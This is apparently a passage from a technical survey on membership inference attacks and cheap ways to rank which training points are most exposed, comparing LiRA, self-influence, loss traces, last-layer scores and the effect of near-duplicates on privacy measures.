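On the logit scale, a point's self-influence is the distance between the means of LiRA's two curves. Exposure also depends on how wide the curves are. If both have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the true-positive rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \frac{|\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}|}{\sigma}\right),$$

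as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* sets out. Here $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the mean scores with and without the point, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The table applies the formula to three points.

| Point | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Found at 1% false positives | Found at 0.1% false positives |
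|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 95% | 82% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 95% | 82% |

Points A and B have the same self-influence, but at a 1% false positive rate the attacker detects A about ten times as often. Point C has half the self-influence of B but is as exposed as A. Ranking the points by self-influence, which is a mean gap, would therefore put C last, although B is the least exposed. Leave-one-out distinguishability avoids this mistake because it compares whole distributions.

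In practice, spreads may vary less between points than in this example. Carlini and colleagues tried a version of LiRA with one spread for all members and another for all non-members. With 1,024 shadow models, this version found 7.9% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.4% when each point had its own spreads. With fewer than 64 shadow models, the shared spreads worked better because a few models give only a rough estimate of each point's spread.

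Jebreel and colleagues used 256 shadow models and trained the CIFAR-10 networks with stronger protection against overfitting. They also identified more members with shared spreads (3.5%) than with individual spreads (2.7%), at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the mean gap on the logit scale therefore probably carries most of the information about exposure. But these rates are calculated over all points, so a few points with unusual spreads would hardly change them.

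To see which points are exposed, Carlini and colleagues divided each point's mean gap by the sum of its two standard deviations. They added unusual images, 1,000 at a time, to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored close to 0, and correctly labelled images from another collection scored somewhat higher. CIFAR-100 images with random labels scored higher still, and CIFAR-10 images with random labels scored highest. Memorisation scores also tend to be high for atypical and mislabelled images, so the two measures agree about these extreme cases.

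When every shadow training set is drawn from one fixed pool, the sets overlap, which makes the spread look too small and inflates estimates of exposure. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* gives a correction for this. If each set contains a fraction $r$ of the pool, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of data is multiplied by $1-r$. With the usual half of the pool, the standard deviation falls by up to 29%. Point B would then seem to have a true-positive rate of 18% at 1% false positives, twice its real rate.

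Measuring risk for each individual has shown differences that averages hide. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found that the number of patients with high attack success rose substantially with the capacity of AI models trained on medical data. Attacks also succeeded disproportionately often on underrepresented groups, defined by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. A summary by Nature Asia (2026) links this risk to the groups' more distinctive data.

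### Why influence has to be unique

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) argued in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* that a membership inference attack depends on a point's influence being unique, not on its strength. A point can strongly affect a model and still be hard to detect if other records that might be in the training data would change the model in a similar way.

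Suppose that a model scores 4 on a record if it trained on that record or a similar one, and 0 otherwise. If the similar record appears in half of the possible training sets, models trained without the first record score 2 on average, which is 2 less than models trained with it. But half of the models trained without it score 4, the same as models trained with it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker can therefore detect the record in only about 2% of the models that trained on it. The attacker would almost always detect a unique record with the same mean gap and little variation in its score.

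Long and colleagues used this idea to attack models that were not overfitted. Their attack first looks for outliers, which are more likely to have a unique influence on the model. It then trains reference models without the target record and tests whether the target model's prediction for that record falls within the range of theirs. The attack selected 16 images from 20,000 MNIST handwritten digits. It could infer their presence in 73.88% of the models, and it was correct 93.36% of the time when it inferred that an image was present. After the researchers added a penalty on large weights, it still succeeded for one image in 34% of the models, without false positives.

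The attack was much weaker on other data. For five patients in a cancer dataset, it reached a precision (the share of "member" verdicts that are correct) of 88.89%, but in only 3.2% of the models. For 13 people in Adult, a dataset for predicting salary class, precision was 73.91% in 5.23% of the models. A model that generalises well can therefore expose a few unusual records. These records were chosen because they were likely to be vulnerable, so the results can't be used to estimate the risk to ordinary ones.

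Long and colleagues also found a record in the Adult dataset that they could not detect in any of the models by querying the record itself, but could detect in some by querying other records. They looked for queries that almost always gave different results on models trained with and without the target record, then combined the evidence. This detected the record in about 15% of the models, with no false positives.

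A neural network learns its features, so its predictions for other inputs can contain evidence of a record's membership that its prediction for the record itself does not. This could not happen in a Gaussian process, because its kernel is fixed.

### Self-influence as a signal of membership

An attacker with access to a model's parameters can compute a point's influence score directly. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, applied the influence-function formula to each candidate point as if the model had trained on it. Their attack classifies a point as a member if its estimated self-influence falls within a chosen range and the model predicts its label correctly.

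Members had scores in a narrow range around zero, while some non-members had very large scores, even though only members had influenced the model. This happens because the estimate is close to zero once the model fits a point well, however large the point's true self-influence, as with the cat labelled "chair". The attack therefore detects how well the current model fits a point, and its scores should not be used to rank members by exposure.

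Cohen and Giryes reported better accuracy than earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They measured accuracy over all points, half of them members, so the gain does not show whether the attack can confidently identify a few people. Easy non-members also have small gradients, so using one range for every point is likely to fail in the same way as using a single loss threshold. The attacker also needs some known members and non-members to choose the range.

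They also saw their results as evidence that parameters reveal more than outputs. Earlier theoretical work had claimed that the best attack needs only the loss. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed later studies and concluded that access to a model's internals sometimes improves attacks slightly, and that the final loss is the strongest single sign of membership.

If attacks mostly detect influential points, they should miss members with little influence. *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models* (Xu and Tan, 2025) found this pattern for LiRA, which tended to identify members with high self-influence and label other members as non-members. LiRA's membership scores also rose with self-influence.

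This is weaker evidence than it seems, because of how Xu and Tan measured self-influence. They took the target model's logit for a point and subtracted the average logit of models that had not trained on it. The version of LiRA that needs less compute calculates almost the same difference, then adjusts for how much those models' logits vary. Self-influence and the LiRA score would therefore be correlated even if neither had any relation to the effect of retraining without the point. A stronger test would measure influence on one set of models and attack another.

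Xu and Tan trained shadow models to imitate the target model's outputs instead of the recorded labels, aiming to find the members that LiRA misses. They then trained a neural network to predict membership from the shadow models' outputs. They report better results than existing attacks on three datasets and four architectures, especially for points with low self-influence.

A new decision rule alone cannot separate the scores of models trained with and without a point if the two distributions almost coincide. But shadow models that imitate the target may share more of its peculiarities, which would reduce the unexplained variation in the score. If so, some points with a small gap between mean scores are more exposed than they appear under LiRA.

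### Explanations that name training points

A company that publishes influence scores can also reveal which examples were in its training data. Some systems explain a prediction by showing the user the training examples that influenced it most. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studied what an attacker can learn from explanations based on influence functions.

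The attacker submits a record and checks whether it appears in the explanation for the model's prediction on it. A record outside the training data cannot appear, so every match proves membership. Shokri and colleagues found that training points frequently appeared as explanations for their own predictions. A point with low self-influence is harder to find this way, since other examples may take its place in the explanation.

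Each explanation can also reveal training records the attacker did not know about. Shokri and colleagues therefore tried to recover the whole training set. Random queries soon stopped revealing new records, because a few unusual records influenced predictions across most of the input space. Many of these were mislabelled records on the border between classes.

One algorithm reconstructs training data by searching for inputs where the records already found have no influence on the prediction. It recovered almost all the training data on datasets with many features. On datasets with few features, submitting each recovered record as a new query still recovered a large part of the data. Unusual points tend to have more influence, so records from minority groups were at particularly high risk.

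### Do attacks agree about which points are exposed?

In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether different attacks on the same model identify the same members, as they would if exposure were easy to measure. They kept the target model fixed and repeated each of seven attacks, including LiRA, six times with different random seeds.

For each pair of repetitions, they divided the number of members that both found by the number that at least one found. This overlap averaged less than 0.4 at a false-positive rate of 10%. The only exception was the simple loss threshold, which always gives the same answer because it involves no randomness. Jebreel and colleagues cite the false-positive rate as 0.1%, apparently because the original paper gives it as 0.1.

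Some disagreement is inevitable at a false positive rate as lenient as 10%. An attack that finds 20% of members at that rate finds only twice as many as guessing would, so many of its correct answers are luck. The variation came mainly from the random division of the attacker's data among shadow models. Using more shadow models improved agreement only slightly.

The attacks remained inconsistent at stricter thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, repeating some of the attacks found about five times as many members in total as a single attempt. Yet for most attacks, fewer than 50 of the 15,000 members were found in every repetition, and fewer than 10 at a rate of 0.1%. Verdicts were more reliable for points flagged every time. When Wang and colleagues kept only the points that every repetition flagged at the 10% rate, more than 95% of LiRA's verdicts were correct.

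Different attacks agreed even less. For most pairs of attacks, the sets of members that each found in every repetition had an overlap below 0.1. LiRA agreed more with a closely related attack that uses the same shadow models. Some of the disagreement is useful, because combining attacks finds more members. On CIFAR-10, the best single attack found 1.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A majority vote among repetitions of one attack found at most 1.8%, but pooling the majority verdicts of four attacks found 5.6%. Another attack may therefore find a point that LiRA misses.

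These experiments used one target model at a time, so they cannot show whether a point stays exposed when the model is retrained. *On the Vulnerability of Data Points Under Multiple Membership Inference Attacks* (Conti, Li and Picek, 2025) applied 77 attacks to many models trained on different subsets of the same data. Existing methods for selecting vulnerable points, including general outlier detection, were unsuitable for finding points vulnerable across attacks and models. When the target model was strongly overfitted, retraining it changed the points' measured vulnerability less than retraining the shadow models or the attack did, so much of the variation came from the attacker's side.

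Jebreel and colleagues repeated the LiRA procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10, training 256 new models each time. For each repetition, they listed every image that the attack correctly identified as a member in at least one model at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Two repetitions shared about half of the images on either list, but only 367 of the 4,833 images listed at least once appeared in all 12 lists. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, so this rate allows no false positives. A single non-member with an extreme score can therefore raise the threshold enough to remove many members from the list.

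Ranking the images does not require this threshold. Jebreel and colleagues ranked each image by the difference between its median LiRA score in models trained with it and in models trained without it. The table shows how closely the sets of highest-ranked images matched.

| Images selected in each repetition | Shared by two repetitions, on average | Shared by all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (top 0.1%) | 26 | 6 |
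| 500 (top 1%) | 330 | 134 |
| 5,000 (top 10%) | 4,157 | 2,633 |

The rank correlation across all 50,000 images was about 0.83. Of the images in one repetition's top 1% but not in another's, about 70% were still in the other's top 3% and 90% in its top 6%.

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that a point's vulnerability depends on how the model generalises and on chance during training, as well as on the point itself. But when the 200,000 models trained for *The Privacy Onion Effect* were split into two halves, both halves gave almost identical rankings of points by vulnerability. Averaged over enough trainings, a point's vulnerability is therefore stable for a given dataset and training method, and much of the disagreement between smaller experiments is measurement error.

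This error also limits how strictly researchers can use LiRA to judge a ranking that takes less compute. If a method shares 330 of its top 500 images with one repetition of LiRA, it matches that repetition as well as another full repetition does.

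## Finding the most exposed points from a single trained model

A developer who has trained one model may want to know which of its training points an attacker could most easily identify. LiRA can find these points, but it requires training tens or hundreds of shadow models, each of which takes as much computation as the original. Several research groups have therefore looked for a score that ranks points by exposure using only the original model. They check a score by running the full attack on a standard dataset and counting how many of the points the attack exposes also have high scores.

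### Scores computed from the last layer

The last layer of most networks is linear. The earlier layers turn an image or a sentence into a list of features, and the last layer takes weighted sums of them. Dorseuil and colleagues treat these features as the fixed inputs of a regression, so that the leave-one-out formulas for linear models apply to the last layer. Each training point passes through the finished network once, and its score depends only on its features and the model's prediction. For a classifier with two labels, the Newton-step score is

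$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and $h$ is the leverage of the point's features. The first factor is large for a badly fitted point and the second for a point with unusual features. The influence-function score has $h$ in place of the second factor, so the two scores differ noticeably only when leverage is high.

With more than two classes, the Newton-step score becomes

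$$g^\top H\,(I-WH)^{-1}g.$$

Here $g$ lists the predicted probability of every class, with 1 subtracted for the recorded class. The matrix $W$ describes how uncertain the prediction is, and $H$ is a small matrix that acts as the leverage. Dropping the bracket gives the influence-function score.

### The test against LiRA

Dorseuil and colleagues tested the scores on eight dataset-model pairs. For each pair, they trained 200 shadow models on random halves of the data and recorded how often LiRA correctly judged whether each point was in the training set. They ranked the points by this success rate and used the ranking as the ground truth for the scores. They then trained 16 more models as targets and computed four scores from each target alone: the loss, the gradient size, the influence-function score and the Newton-step score.

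The main measure is the share of LiRA's most exposed 1% of points that appear in the top 5% by a given score. On CIFAR-10, each target model trained on 25,000 images, so this is the share of the 250 most exposed images that are among the 1,250 with the highest scores. A random ranking would find 5% of them.

| Data and model | Loss | Gradient norm | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
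| House prices, linear regression with a weight penalty | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.3% |
| House prices, fully connected network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| Energy use of buildings, fully connected network | 12.5% | 14.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Blood-cell images (BloodMNIST), linear layer on DINOv2 | 74.3% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
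| Film-review sentences, small BERT with all layers trained | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Film-review sentences, linear layer on BERT | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 8.2% |

(DINOv2 and BERT are pre-trained models for images and text. In the two "linear layer" rows, training changed only a new last layer, known as a linear probe.)

The last-layer scores beat the loss in seven of the eight settings. Four of those wins are convincing, with margins of 9 to 23 percentage points. The other three are weak evidence. The margins for linear regression and the fully trained BERT are 1 point or less. The energy dataset is so small that its top 1% contains only a few buildings, and its results varied by more than 30 points between target models.

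The exception is the linear probe on BERT, where the loss did slightly better. Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that this model learned very little, since its training loss hardly fell, and they note that few of its points were vulnerable.

The weak result for linear regression, where the theory fits best, is probably due to noise in LiRA's ranking. If the attack can only guess at a point, its success rate over 200 models has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so luck alone would lift 1% of such points above 58%. A regression with thousands of houses and few features exposes almost none of them, so its "most exposed 1%" is mostly lucky guesses. The results for the top 0.1%, about eight houses per model, support this explanation. The Newton-step score's top 0.1% contained 36% of the houses in LiRA's top 0.1%, while the loss's contained 6%.

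A stricter test compares lists of equal length. On CIFAR-10, the top 1% of images by the Newton-step score included 25.6% of LiRA's top 1%, while the top 1% by loss included 17.3%. The score is still far from a replacement for LiRA, because two full repetitions of the attack shared about two thirds of their top 1% in Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, which used a different network. Over all the images, the rank correlation with LiRA was nearly the same for the Newton-step score (0.814) and the loss (0.813), so leverage improves the ranking only at the top.

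The scores matched other attacks less well, especially in regression. One such attack, RMIA (the robust membership inference attack), compares the target point with other points instead of comparing models trained with and without it. The last-layer scores estimate the effect of removing a point, which is what LiRA exploits, so a closer match with LiRA is expected. The last-layer scores were still better than the loss at finding the points most exposed to RMIA.

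Dorseuil and colleagues also scored points that the target model had not trained on, using a version of the formula for adding a point. The share found rose to 78.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.8% on CIFAR-100. The share found using the loss also rose, to 74.6% and 43.2%. Training on a point shrinks the error that made it exposed, which hides part of the evidence. A developer who can hold a record back before deciding whether to include it will therefore get a better estimate of its risk.

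### What the scores cost

Training the 200 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took 13 GPU-hours, while scoring every training image on one target model took 30 seconds, about 1,600 times faster. For the blood-cell images, training the shadow models took 50 hours and scoring took 15 seconds, a factor of 12,000. Dorseuil and colleagues put the general speedup at 1,000 to 10,000 times. This excludes the time spent training the target model, since the developer needs that model anyway. If someone has to train a model just to compute the scores, the speedup over training 200 shadow models is at most 200 times.

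Using the whole network instead of its last layer took more computation and worked less well. On CIFAR-10, influence functions over all the parameters took 2.2 hours per target, and their top 1% contained only 14.9% of LiRA's top 1%. This is only weak evidence that the earlier layers don't matter, because the calculation converged only with very heavy damping, which reduces the effect of differences in curvature and brings the score closer to a plain gradient norm.

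### Where last-layer scores weaken

In a ninth test, on 100 classes of ImageNet, the loss found 22.1% of the most exposed images and the Newton-step score found 18.3%. This difference is within the variation between target models, so the cautious interpretation is that leverage added nothing. Some of these networks had fitted up to 99% of their training labels. The table compares this result with three others, ordered by how often LiRA was right about an average point.

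| Dataset | LiRA's average success | Found by loss | Found by Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | 57% | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68% | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77% | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 83% | 22.1% | 18.3% |

Both scores get worse at finding the most exposed points as the model leaks more, the opposite of what an auditor would want. The four settings differ in many ways, so the trend is only suggestive, but there are good reasons to expect it. Dorseuil and colleagues argue that once a network fits nearly every label, the small losses that remain no longer reflect how hard each point was to learn. Leverage and loss also ranked the ImageNet images very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.59 on CIFAR-100, so combining them added little. Dorseuil and colleagues also had to approximate the curvature with K-FAC, which may have reduced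 accuracy. LiRA may also succeed almost every time on so many images that choosing a top 1% among them is partly arbitrary.

### Recording losses during training

Shadow models show whether a low final loss means a point was easy or the model memorised it. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, look for the same information in the model's own training run. Early in training, a network has learned general patterns but memorised few individual examples. A typical image already has a low loss by then, while an outlier's loss stays high until the network memorises it.

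The method records the loss of every training point after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Each point's score is the interquartile range of its losses. With 100 epochs, this means sorting the point's 100 losses and subtracting the 25th percentile from the 75th. An image that the network learns in the first few epochs scores close to zero. The loss of one oddly coloured frog in CIFAR-10 stayed high and erratic until about epoch 70, then dropped to almost zero.

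Pollock and colleagues trained a network on half of each dataset and attacked it using LiRA with 256 shadow models. They counted a point as vulnerable if the attack identified it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, then measured precision, the share of vulnerable points among the 1% with the highest scores. The second column below, calculated from their counts, is the precision of a random choice. (CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.)

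| Dataset | Random choice | Final loss | Gradient norm | Loss trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21% | 20% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24% | 27% | 22% | 97% |
| CINIC-10 | 13% | 30% | 29% | 94% |

On CIFAR-100, the final loss and the gradient norm were practically no better than chance at identifying the most exposed points. The loss trace did as well as some real attacks. Its precision in identifying CIFAR-10 images vulnerable to any of three attacks was 93%, compared with 96% for RMIA with two shadow models.

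An image may be vulnerable in one target model by chance, so Pollock and colleagues also retrained the target up to ten times with different seeds. Of the images with the highest scores, 96% were vulnerable in at least half of the models and 77% in all of them. Vulnerability across retrained models is closer to a property of the image itself, and the scores still identify it with high precision.

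Using a point's losses from the whole of training matters more than the exact formula. The average loss over training had a precision of 91% to 96% on the three datasets, while the largest single loss had a precision of only 13% to 42%. The drop in loss from one early epoch to the end of training had a precision of 51% to 78%. This drop imitates self-influence most directly, but the model at a single epoch is a noisy substitute for one that was never trained on the point.

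Recording the losses added no measurable time to training. If the developer trains on distorted images and needs an extra pass over the originals, each epoch takes about 20% longer. The main restriction is that someone must record the losses during training or save enough copies of the model to recover them. If neither was done, last-layer scores can still be computed from the finished model, but loss traces can't.

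### Why studies disagree about loss and gradients

Using the final loss identified most of the exposed CIFAR-10 images in one study and hardly any in the other. In *Is My Data Safe?*, Leemann, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) compared more than 20 predictors of attack success on vision and language models and concluded that vulnerable points can be predicted efficiently. According to Pollock and colleagues, the final loss was the best predictor in that comparison.

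The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Leemann and colleagues related each predictor to attack success in general, whereas Pollock and colleagues focused on the few most vulnerable points. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Pollock and colleagues also found a low rank correlation between final loss and LiRA over all points, between 0.01 and 0.33, while Dorseuil and colleagues found 0.81 for CIFAR-10.

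How far training had progressed probably accounts for much of the rest. Pollock and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, until their networks fitted over 99% of the training labels, while Dorseuil and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network for 25 epochs. A network's final loss can identify outliers while the network still fits them imperfectly, but once it fits every point, only the record of its training can identify them. Dorseuil and colleagues did not test loss traces, so settling this would require a direct comparison on the same models.

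Results for the gradient norm vary similarly. Tobaben, Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned large pre-trained image classifiers and found that large gradients at the end of training correlated strongly with vulnerability (*Understanding Practical Membership Privacy of Deep Learning*). The blood-cell test also used a pre-trained image model, and is the only classification setting in the first table where the gradient norm beat the loss. Gradients may therefore be a fair guide when training starts from good features, but a poor one when a network learns its features from scratch.

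### Cumulative loss and curvature

Other researchers have looked for quick ways to estimate Feldman's memorisation score, with privacy as one use among several. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) adds up a point's loss over all of training. This "cumulative sample loss" ranks points in practically the same order as the average loss that Pollock and colleagues tried. So essentially the same measure both resembles the memorisation score and can be used to find the points that LiRA exposes.

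Ravikumar and colleagues also derive a bound. Combining two of their theorems gives, for averages over points,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mem}] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CSL}]-\xi+\beta}{L},$$

where CSL is the cumulative loss, $L$ is the largest possible loss, $\beta$ is the most that removing one point can change any loss, and $\xi$ is an offset. A group of points with low cumulative loss must have low average memorisation. The bound gives no guarantee in the other direction, since a point that no training run can fit has a high cumulative loss but is not memorised.

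The reported cosine similarity between cumulative loss and the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang obtained by retraining is very high. But cosine similarity tends to be high for numbers that are never negative. If memorisation scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a useless score that gave every point the same value would have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with them. The tests against LiRA are better evidence that cumulative loss is useful for privacy.

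An older family of scores uses input curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends under small changes to the example itself, such as to the pixels of an image. The Hessian in influence functions instead describes curvature with respect to the model's parameters. High input curvature suggests that the model has fitted that one image and not slightly altered versions of it. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proved that a stronger differential-privacy guarantee forces the average input curvature down. The first step of the proof shows that with a guarantee of $\varepsilon$, removing a point changes its expected loss by at most $L(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, because the removal cannot reduce any outcome's probability to less than $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times its original value. The theorem does not establish that low curvature implies privacy, and it covers only average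 curvature, so an individual point with low curvature may still be exposed.

Ravikumar and colleagues estimate that cumulative loss takes about a fourteenth as much computation as input curvature, and about a ten-thousandth as much as retraining. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues report that a later score, which accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, correlates highly with memorisation and is about ten times faster to compute than cumulative loss. This speedup comes partly from stopping training early, when the size of the network's weights peaks, so a developer who will train the model to the end anyway gains less.

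Curvature has also been applied to image generators, which have no labels to memorise. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a training image's memorisation as how much the log-odds of generating it change when it is in the training data. During training, curvature on the training images tracked how often the model reproduced its most memorised images, while the loss on held-out images did not reveal the problem. Comparing curvature on training and held-out images gives a rule for when to stop training, rather than a ranking of individual images.

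### Does the last layer suffice?

Feldman and Zhang seem to have shown in 2020 that last-layer scores should fail to identify memorised examples. They trained a 50-layer network on all of CIFAR-100, then kept the features entering its last layer fixed while training 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets. This was 720 times faster than retraining whole networks, but only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks.

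The approach went wrong because the new last layers still benefited from the images left out of their training, since their features came from a network trained on those images. The new last layers reached 75.8% accuracy on test images, almost the same as the original network's 75.9%, while whole networks trained on 70% of the data reached only 72.3%. Feldman and Zhang concluded that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which place a memorised image's features close to those of other images in its class.

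Last-layer scores use features with the same flaw, but the two studies tested different uses of the last layer. On the same dataset, these scores identified 37% of the most exposed images, more than seven times as many as expected by chance.

| | Feldman and Zhang | Dorseuil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Retrain the last layer on random subsets | Apply a formula to one trained last layer |
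| Quantity | Change in the chance of a correct label | Estimated change in the loss |
| Use | Count the points above a fixed level | Put the points in order |
| Compared with | Memorisation scores from retraining whole networks | LiRA's success on retrained whole networks |

The most plausible way to reconcile the two studies is that the last layer preserves some of the order of self-influence but not its size, though neither study tested this. For example, removing three images might raise their losses by 4, 3 and 2, while the last-layer estimates are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The ranking is correct, although every estimate is a hundred times too small. Leaving each image out of only the last layer's training would not change its predicted label, so the count of memorised labels would be zero. But a memorised image may still have slightly odd features and a slightly higher loss than its neighbours,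 and a ranking can use these differences.

If this account is right, last-layer scores should work best when the earlier layers never trained on the points, and worst when those layers have fully fitted them. The best result in the first table, 90% on blood cells, does come from a frozen pre-trained model, and the worst among the image datasets comes from ImageNet networks that fitted nearly all their labels. The low figure for the linear probe on BERT is less consistent with this account, unless there were few exposed points to find. Feldman and Zhang published their memorisation scores for CIFAR-100, so researchers could test this directly by ranking the same images with a last-layer score.

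*Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) uses a model's internal features before the model has memorised anything. It interrupts training once the median loss has fallen sharply, typically by 95%. By then the model classifies easy examples from general patterns. The method checks whether each example's features explain its label, and predicts that the model will go on to memorise the examples where they do not. The paper reports few false alarms and many correct detections, at 50 times the speed of the alternative.

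### Reading a high or a low score

A high score suggests that a point is exposed but doesn't prove it. On CIFAR-10, about half of the top 5% by the Newton-step score were also in LiRA's top 5%, and about one in eight were in LiRA's top 1%. Loss traces justify more confidence, at least for networks trained like those of Pollock and colleagues, who found that 92% of the top 1% and 76% of the top 5% were vulnerable. Neither score is a probability, so an auditor still has to run the attack to learn how often it would succeed on a particular record.

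Testing a shortlist of 50 points takes as many shadow models as testing 50,000, because the same set of models can be used to test every point. The scores are more useful for deciding whether the full attack is worth running, or for choosing which records to focus on when auditing a training method.

There is also no natural cut-off above which a point counts as exposed. Do and colleagues warn that memorisation proxies based on curvature, training history and attacks use different scales, so their raw values can't be compared. Even comparing the same score between models can mislead. Pollock and colleagues suggest that a model's average loss-trace score might indicate its overall risk, and this average rose with leakage across datasets. But among their three CIFAR-10 networks, the one that leaked least had the highest average. *The Tail Tells All* (2025) proposes a separate method for estimating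 a whole model's vulnerability without reference models.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, especially with the Newton-step score. The top 5% by that score missed 37% of the most exposed images on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CIFAR-100. A thoroughly memorised point, such as the cat labelled "chair", can be missed because its score is almost zero once the model fits the label. A low loss-trace score is more reassuring. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, almost every vulnerable image was in the upper half of the ranking. On CIFAR-100, about 5% were in the lower half, which is roughly 300 images that LiRA could identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These loss-trace results count only images vulnerable to LiRA, which missed about 7% of the CIFAR-10 images vulnerable to at least one of the three attacks.

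## Near-duplicates and the limits of self-influence

A record can have low self-influence even if the model has learned its content very well. This happens when the training data also contains a near-duplicate, such as a reprint of the same article with small edits. If the record is removed, the model can still learn its content from the copy.

### Why copies lower self-influence

The effect can be calculated exactly for a Gaussian process. Suppose that a training set contains $n$ identical copies of a point, and nothing else in it helps to predict the point's label. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the copies move the average prediction a fraction $n/(n+\lambda)$ of the way to the recorded label, where $\lambda$ is larger when labels are noisier. Removing one copy leaves $n-1$, so the effect of a single copy is

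$$\frac{n}{n+\lambda}-\frac{n-1}{n-1+\lambda}=\frac{\lambda}{(n+\lambda)(n-1+\lambda)}.$$

The table shows how far the prediction moves when $\lambda = 1$.

| Copies in the training data | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 67% |
| 5 | 3% | 83% |
| 9 | 1% | 90% |

With more copies, the model fits the label better, but the self-influence of each copy falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of copies. Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to image classifiers and obtained a $\lambda$ of about 3.5, though the fit was only rough. At that value, each of nine copies has about 11% of the influence that a single copy would have on its own.

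*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes the extreme case where the model can learn everything about a kind of example from one instance. If the data contain two or more examples of that kind, each has a leave-one-out influence of zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by adding the points in random orders and averaging what each contributes when added. Each of $m$ interchangeable examples is equally likely to be added first, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) applies the rule to whole groups of training points.

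Real text shows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that about 38,000 of their two million news articles had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorisation scores (correlation −0.39). In contrast, measures based on whether a model reproduces a text rise with the number of copies.

### Low self-influence, high reproduction

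Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both quantities on the same records. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B on 1,500 records, each a question paired with an answer. Of these, 1,000 were unique and the other 500 formed 100 families of five. Each family contained one question with its real answer and four copies, each with one token of the answer replaced by a random one.

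The influence estimates come from 1,000 models, each trained on a random subset that had a 50% chance of including any given record. They form a matrix of 2.25 million entries, one for each record's effect on the loss of every record, itself included, with the self-influences on the diagonal.

To measure reproduction, they took a model trained on all the records, gave it each question, and compared its output with the real answer. They scored the match with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

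| Average over records | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records but five times the text overlap. Almost all of them had lower self-influence than the unique records, so ranking by self-influence would put the records that the model reproduces best at the bottom.

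The true leave-one-out influence of these records is probably even lower than 0.495. In this design, a training set that excludes a record still contains two of its four near-duplicates on average, whereas removing only that record from the full dataset would leave all four.

BLEU measures overlap in wording, not whether sensitive information is disclosed. According to one record, a fish wholesaler, identified by name, invented the name "Chilean sea bass" in 1977. The model reproduced most of this explanation, for a BLEU score of 0.50, but got the wholesaler's name and the date wrong. If the wholesaler's name had been the sensitive detail, the model would not have leaked it.

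The last row of the table is a ratio that Meeus and colleagues call the Top-1 Influence Margin. A unique record influences its own prediction far more than any other record does. When a record has near-duplicates, they influence its prediction almost as much as the record itself does, so the ratio is close to 1.

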